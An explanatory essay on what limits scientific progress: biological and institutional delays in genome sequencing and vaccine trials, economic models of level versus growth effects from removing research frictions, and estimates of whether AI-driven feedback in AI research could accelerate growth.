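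Eight people are too few to represent the field, and their expertise is in biomedicine, not in forecasting AI. Their doubts about waiting for blood samples and delayed effects are the strongest evidence, because they know these constraints directly. Their doubts about hypotheses are weaker evidence, because coming up with hypotheses is reasoning, and current systems are a poor guide to how well future ones will do it.

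All eight thought that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately. Hebenstreit and colleagues hide part of this problem by classifying ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, though much of that time is spent waiting for other people. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, while in another a reviewer spent about six hours on each round. A machine that reviewed a paper in a minute would save most of the 17 weeks only if journals accepted its review.

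### Waiting for biology and waiting for people

The Human Genome Project shows that an experiment can be slow for reasons that have almost nothing to do with biology. Extracting DNA takes hours, but reading it took 13 years, mainly because the machines were slow and expensive and researchers had to develop better ones. The public project took about four years to read its first billion letters and four months to read its second. The cost of reading a genome has since fallen by several orders of magnitude, and in 2022 a Stanford team read a patient's genome in just over five hours.

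Better reasoning helped here too. Celera, a private company that raced the public project, broke the genome into millions of random pieces and used software to reassemble them, which avoided much of the slow work of mapping where each piece belonged. But about 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003. Much of the missing part consisted of long repeated stretches. A piece shorter than a repeat can fit in several places, so different arrangements of the genome would have produced the same pieces, and no software could determine which was correct. Researchers filled most of the gaps by 2022 with machines that read much longer pieces.

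In vaccine development, biology accounts for more of the delay. The table breaks down the work on Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, starting on 11 January, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

| Stage | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final design (13 January) | 2 | Reasoning from earlier coronavirus research |
| First volunteer receives a dose (16 March) | 63 | Manufacturing, quality tests and permission |
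| Main trial begins (27 July) | 133 | Early trials of safety and dose, and preparation |
| First result on effectiveness (16 November) | 112 | Recruitment, two doses and enough infections |
| US authorisation (18 December) | 32 | Safety follow-up and official review |

The design took two of the 342 days, so doing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. It also depended on years of experiments on related viruses, from which researchers had learned which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

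Of the other 340 days, 42 were needed to let immunity develop. The two doses were 28 days apart, and the trial counted infections only from 14 days after the second. The trial then had to continue until enough people fell ill. A larger trial would have reached that point sooner but cost more. If 0.3% of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, an unvaccinated group of 15,000 will have 45 cases a month and a group of 30,000 will have 90.

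Researchers could also have infected vaccinated volunteers deliberately, which would have removed most of the wait for infections. British researchers infected 36 healthy young people in 2021 to study the disease. Before then, no country allowed deliberate infection with this virus, because doctors had no dependable treatment if someone became seriously ill. Even if a country had allowed it, researchers would have learned little about how well the vaccine worked in older people, who needed it most.

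Government funding had already removed a great deal of the waiting from COVID-19 vaccine development. Vaccines had usually taken around ten years to develop. Companies normally finish one stage before paying for the next, since most candidates fail. In 2020 governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so doses were ready within days of authorisation.

Before the main trials, experts couldn't reliably predict which COVID-19 vaccines would succeed. The German company CureVac used the same general method as Moderna and targeted the same protein, but its vaccine prevented only 48% of symptomatic cases in its main trial, compared with 94% for Moderna's. New variants of the virus explain part of the difference, and CureVac's lower dose and unmodified RNA probably explain much of the rest. A reasoner with a better model of the immune system might have predicted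 a gap without the main trials, but would have had trouble predicting its size.

COVID-19 trials could recruit almost any adult, but trials for many other diseases compete for a small number of patients. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make this worse by finding treatments for ever narrower groups. Suppose 5,000 patients a year are willing to join trials for a disease, and AI divides it into ten equally common types, each with its own treatment. A trial that needs 1,000 patients of one type would take two years to fill. But a well-targeted treatment may work better. If its effect were twice as large, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients, or 250, and would fill in six months.

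Detecting a rare side effect requires giving the treatment to many people, however well researchers reason about it. If a vaccine harms one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 15,000 people has only about a 14% chance of including a case. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder at roughly that rate, and doctors recognised it in 2021 only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Once they had patients to examine, they identified the unusual antibodies involved within weeks.

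## Whether removing frictions would change the growth rate or only the level

Better grants, fuller records and well-chosen experiments would let researchers learn more from the same effort, but the faster pace of discovery might not last. A reform has a growth effect if it produces a lasting increase in the rate at which knowledge or income grows, and a level effect if it produces a lasting gain in the amount of knowledge or income but growth then returns to its old rate. Which effect a reform has depends mainly on how past discoveries affect how hard new ones are to make, and on whether progress leads to more research effort.

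### The knowledge equation

Economists describe the growth of knowledge with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge, for which economists usually use total factor productivity, and dA/dt is how much it increases in a year.
- S is the number of researchers.
- λ is how well research divides among many people. If it is 1, doubling the researchers doubles progress. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
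- φ is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is above zero and harder if it is below zero.
- δ is how much researchers achieve with a given S and A. A friction that wastes half of all effort halves δ when λ is 1.

The exponent λ is the one that appeared as δ in the growth model described earlier, and 1 − φ is that model's β. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

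growth rate of A = δ × S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, growth slows as knowledge accumulates unless the number of researchers rises too. Growth stays steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A, so

steady growth rate of A = λ × n ÷ (1 − φ)

This formula doesn't contain δ. A society that wastes most of its research effort therefore ends up with the same growth rate as one that wastes none, as long as the wasted share stays constant. A reform speeds up progress at first, but researchers then reach the harder discoveries sooner, and growth slows back to its old rate. The gain in knowledge remains, and if the reform multiplies δ by m, knowledge ends up m^(1/(1−φ)) times as high as it would have been without the reform.

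### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1, 1 − φ is 3.1 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Steady growth is then 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) puts 1 − φ at about 3 for the US economy. The 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues puts it at 3.4 and finds that research effort had grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s.

The table shows the effects of two reforms. The first doubles δ. The second multiplies δ by 6.7 by removing waste of 85%, the disputed estimate for biomedical research.

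| Years after the reform | Growth after doubling δ | Extra knowledge | Growth after removing 85% waste | Extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10% | 3.0% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 15% | 2.1% | 58% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 22% | 1.5% | 77% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 25% | 1.3% | 83% |
| Eventually | 1.3% | 25% | 1.3% | 84% |

Removing 85% waste would make research effort nearly seven times as effective, but it would raise the level of knowledge by only 84%, because each advance makes the next one harder. At 1.3% a year, an 84% gain takes about 47 years, so people would always know what they would otherwise have learned 47 years later, including how to treat diseases that would have killed them. Doubling δ would put them about 17 years ahead.

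The size of a level effect also varies widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − φ at only 0.2 for computer chips, so doubling δ there would eventually put 32 times as many transistors on a chip as there would otherwise be. Their highest estimate for corn is 7.2, at which doubling δ would raise yields by only 10%. The gain for chips amounts to only five doublings, or ten years of progress at the industry's usual pace.

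The number of researchers can't grow by 4% a year forever if the population grows more slowly. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, the steady growth rate of knowledge would fall to about 0.3% a year. Doubling δ would still eventually leave knowledge 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, but the extra growth would take four times as long to fade.

### When discoveries stay equally easy

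The result changes completely if φ is exactly 1. The economist Paul Romer made this assumption in 1990, in a model that later helped him win a Nobel prize. The A on the right-hand side of the growth equation then disappears, which leaves

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ

Doubling δ now doubles the growth rate permanently. Permanently doubling the number of researchers does the same if λ is 1. A government could therefore keep growth higher as long as it kept paying the extra researchers. Bloom and colleagues point out that assuming constant research productivity means assuming that such subsidies have a growth effect, and that most papers on growth from the preceding decade made this assumption.

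Romer reasoned that an engineer today can use everything engineers have learned over the past century, so she should achieve more than an equally able engineer 100 years ago. But he chose the value 1 largely for mathematical convenience. According to *Draft for comment*, he wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model" and that only evidence could show whether research opportunities were running out.

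Jones pointed out in 1995 that, contrary to Romer's model, the number of American researchers had grown about fivefold between 1950 and 1987 without a comparable rise in economic growth. The estimated φ for the US economy is around −2, far below the value of 1 that Romer assumed.

Growth rates can change, though. Romer calculated that if income per person had grown by 2% a year for the last thousand years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year, so growth must have been slower for most of that time. The knowledge equation can explain the change without setting φ to 1, because population growth, n, also rose.

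### Frictions that worsen as science grows

A constant friction lowers δ, but a friction that gets worse as research expands changes the exponents, so removing it would change the growth rate. Missed results could be one such friction, since researchers in a larger field can follow a smaller share of its results and may repeat more work.

With the same allowance for duplication as before, λ is 0.75, 1 − φ is 2.4 and steady growth is 1.25%. If better communication prevented all the duplication, λ would rise to 1 and growth would rise permanently to about 1.7%. Preventing half of the loss from duplication would raise λ to 0.875 and growth to about 1.5%. The full gain is probably out of reach, because two good teams will sometimes have the same idea at the same time.

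Other frictions may worsen as knowledge grows rather than as the number of researchers grows. Old theories could become harder to dislodge as more work comes to depend on them, and badly organised teaching wastes more time when there is more to teach. If friction of this kind cut the useful share of effort by 29% each time knowledge doubled, it would account for 0.5 of the 3.1 in the worked example. Preventing it would raise growth from 1.3% to 1.5%.

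These frictions lower the long-run growth rate only if they keep getting worse indefinitely. If waste rises from 20% of effort to 60% and then stays there, it slows growth during the rise, and removing it later raises the level but not the long-run growth rate. Estimates of waste from a single period can't show whether waste is still rising or has leveled off.

### Institutions that keep improving

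A society could also raise growth by improving its institutions every year instead of once. If δ itself grows at a rate x, steady growth becomes

(λ × n + x) ÷ (1 − φ)

With x at 1%, growth in the worked example rises from 1.3% to 1.6% for as long as the improvement continues. Removing frictions can't sustain that improvement forever, because the useful share of effort can't exceed 100%. If 15% of effort is useful today and that share grows by 1% a year, it reaches 100% after about 190 years. If half is useful today, it takes about 70 years. After that, δ could keep rising only through better tools and methods, which are new technology rather than the removal of waste.

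Education has the same kind of limit. Jones gives the example of researchers who become 5% more productive with each year of schooling. Twenty years of schooling would make them much more productive than people with none, but only by a fixed amount. To keep growth up this way, every generation would have to study longer than the last.

Temporary gains have nevertheless produced most of modern American growth. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, the one source that could continue indefinitely in his model. He attributes the rest to more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people working in research around the world. If growth is about 2% a year, it would eventually fall to about 0.4% without these temporary sources.

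The distinction between level and growth effects matters less in practice than in theory, because a series of level effects kept American growth well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. Jones expects more of these effects, since many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, never had the chance to do research. Finding such people would bring a one-time gain, but it could take most of a century.

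*Draft for comment* adds that these models have no separate term for institutions, although economists widely agree that institutions have a large effect on growth. An institution's effects could show up in δ, λ, φ or even S in the knowledge equation, so a reformer needs to know how the institution causes waste to tell which kind of effect to expect.

### Researchers that output can buy

The number of human researchers depends on the size of the population, but the number of AI researchers would depend on how many computers people can afford. Research improves technology, which makes people richer, so they could buy more computers to do more research.

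Suppose each 1% improvement in technology brings k% more research effort, in addition to the 4% yearly growth from other sources. With λ at 1, steady growth becomes

n ÷ (1 − φ − k)

| Extra research effort per 1% of progress (k) | Steady growth | Eventual gain from doubling δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 25% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 39% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 88% |
| 3% | 40% | About 1,000-fold |
| More than 3.1% | Growth keeps rising | No steady level to compare |

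Feedback increases the knowledge lost to frictions long before growth explodes. When k is 2, removing the same friction adds 88% to knowledge instead of 25%, because each gain supports further research.

Once λ × k exceeds 1 − φ, growth keeps accelerating even without any effort from outside. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), including the extreme case in which output would become infinite in a finite time. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the model can still illustrate the effect of a friction. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and λ × k exceeds 1 − φ by 0.5. In the model, output becomes infinite after 100 years. Doubling δ shortens this to 50 years, so removing a friction changes only the timing of the acceleration.

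A k of 3.1 is hard to reach through ordinary economic growth. If AI laboratories spend a fixed share of national output on computers, and capital earns a third of national income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output and research effort by about 1.5%. Falling computer prices would raise this figure further.

The requirement is much easier to meet if machines also replace workers in producing goods, including more machines, because a fixed number of workers would no longer limit production. If each machine then produced 25% more, the stock of machines would multiply about 25% faster, so a higher level of knowledge would raise the growth rate of output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, reports that growth models consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. It estimates that such growth is about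 as likely as not this century if automation is nearly complete.

### Inputs that can't replace one another

The feedback is weaker if AI researchers need something that doesn't multiply with them. Extra thinking helps less and less when the computers that run experiments stay the same. Economists often describe this with the following formula, in which L is the amount of thinking, K is the amount of computing, and both are 1 today:

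speed of research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, more thinking can raise research speed only up to a ceiling. At −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on thinking. As ρ approaches zero, the ceiling disappears.

| ρ | 100 times the thinking | A million times the thinking | Ceiling |
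|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 3.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 6.0 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |

Tom Davidson discusses this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). The research group Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate from American manufacturing equivalent to a ρ of −0.4. If AI research had the same ρ, unlimited thinking could make it only about six times as fast.

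Davidson gives many reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide. Economists mostly estimate ρ from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas AI could increase the amount of thinking a million-fold. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, because firms find ways to use whatever they have plenty of.

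Davidson's most interesting argument is that AI researchers need experiments rather than computing as such. If they make their algorithms twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same computers. A sceptic could answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that these would still need just as much computing. Davidson replies that over the past decade laboratories could run fewer and fewer experiments of that relative size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a hard limit, but the number of researchers was also growing, which may have hidden a partial limit.

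He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. In that range, a shortage of computing power would barely slow the early part of an acceleration but could end it later. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a very large acceleration, in which software improvements within a year have the same effect as 100,000 times as much training hardware.

A commenter on the essay objected to the formula itself. In a world with today's computers but only one slow researcher, the same calculation with a ρ of around −0.4 would imply that adding billions of brilliant researchers could make research only a few times faster, which is absurd. The ceiling depends on which input is scarce at the start. With a ρ of −0.4, raising the weight on thinking from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the ceiling from 5.7 times to 56 times. Predicting the ceiling therefore requires knowing how short of computing power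 laboratories already are, as well as ρ.

Whole economies have similar weak links. If software makes up 2% of output and the formula has a ρ of −1, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who model an economy in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Because tasks can't easily replace one another, the tasks people still do, which improve slowly, hold growth back.

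Davidson and three co-authors were more optimistic in 2026. In their model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines take over the remaining human tasks before those tasks become the main constraint.

Even with a permanent weak link, the level effect could be large. If machines did 90% of the work at no cost and people still had to do the rest, output could rise tenfold with a ρ of −1. Spread over 20 years, that would be about 12% growth a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly argues that regulation and people's preference for human-made goods could keep large parts of the economy from being automated but still allow enormous temporary growth.

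### How strong the feedback is today

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how close AI research is to the point where progress would speed up even if laboratories stopped adding staff and computers. For that to happen, better AI would have to increase effective research effort by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

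They break the loop into three links:

- **Effort to algorithms.** The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. A 1% increase in effort therefore brings about 1% more efficiency in the long run. For the US economy in the worked example, it brings only about 0.3%.
- **Algorithms to ability.** A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, by about 0.065 points.
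- **Ability to effort.** This is how much more research a laboratory gets done with a model that scores one point higher. Almost no direct evidence exists.

The loop sustains itself only if the last number exceeds about 15%. At 15%, a 1% gain in efficiency would increase research effort by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%, which is enough to produce the next 1% gain.

To estimate how much a gain in efficiency increases effort, Cunningham and colleagues compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which implies that a 1% gain in efficiency increases effort by only about 0.6%, so the acceleration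 fades. For it not to fade, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because employees were judging their own productivity and their work is only one input to research, alongside computing. On the other hand, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

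The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that they improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. All else equal, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which today's 9% already exceeds. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

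Acceleration is also less likely if, as work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests, many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. Better algorithms would then bring little further benefit once laboratories stopped making their training runs larger.

An acceleration could also be brief, because Amdahl's law applies to AI training. If AI can improve only a step that uses half the computing, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they think brief accelerations are likely.

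A constant waste of research effort doesn't change any of these percentages. If a laboratory stopped duplicating its own experiments, it would progress sooner, but that alone wouldn't move the loop past the threshold. Frictions outside the laboratory could matter more if they stop research effort from growing. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a laboratory that can't get more computers has to rely entirely on better software.

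### From discovery to economic growth

Discoveries raise incomes only after people start using them. American power stations began selling electricity in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in the country's factories in 1899. They didn't provide half until around 1920. Owners had to rebuild factories designed around a single steam engine to benefit fully from electricity.

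If every discovery takes the same time to spread, the delay lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. An economy that uses knowledge 20 years after its discovery grows as fast as one that uses it at once, but it is always 20 years behind. At 1.3% growth, removing the delay would raise output by about 29%, slightly more than doubling δ does in the worked example. Helping firms adopt existing ideas might therefore raise output as much as making research twice as efficient.

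A delay between discovery and use slows growth if it keeps getting longer. If it lengthens by one year every decade, the economy takes ten years to put nine years of discoveries to use, and growth falls by a tenth. *Draft for comment* mentions a growing backlog of unused inventions as one possible cause of falling research productivity, since total factor productivity rises only when firms put an idea to use.

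A delay in using new knowledge also reduces output more when knowledge grows quickly. If knowledge grew by 10% a year, an economy 20 years behind would produce only about 15% of what it could with the latest knowledge. AI seems to be spreading slowly compared with its progress on tests. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

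Slow adoption weakens only part of the feedback from output to research. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research on the day the model finishes training. But if it needs revenue to buy more computers, it has to either wait for customers to find a use for the model or persuade investors to pay in the meantime.
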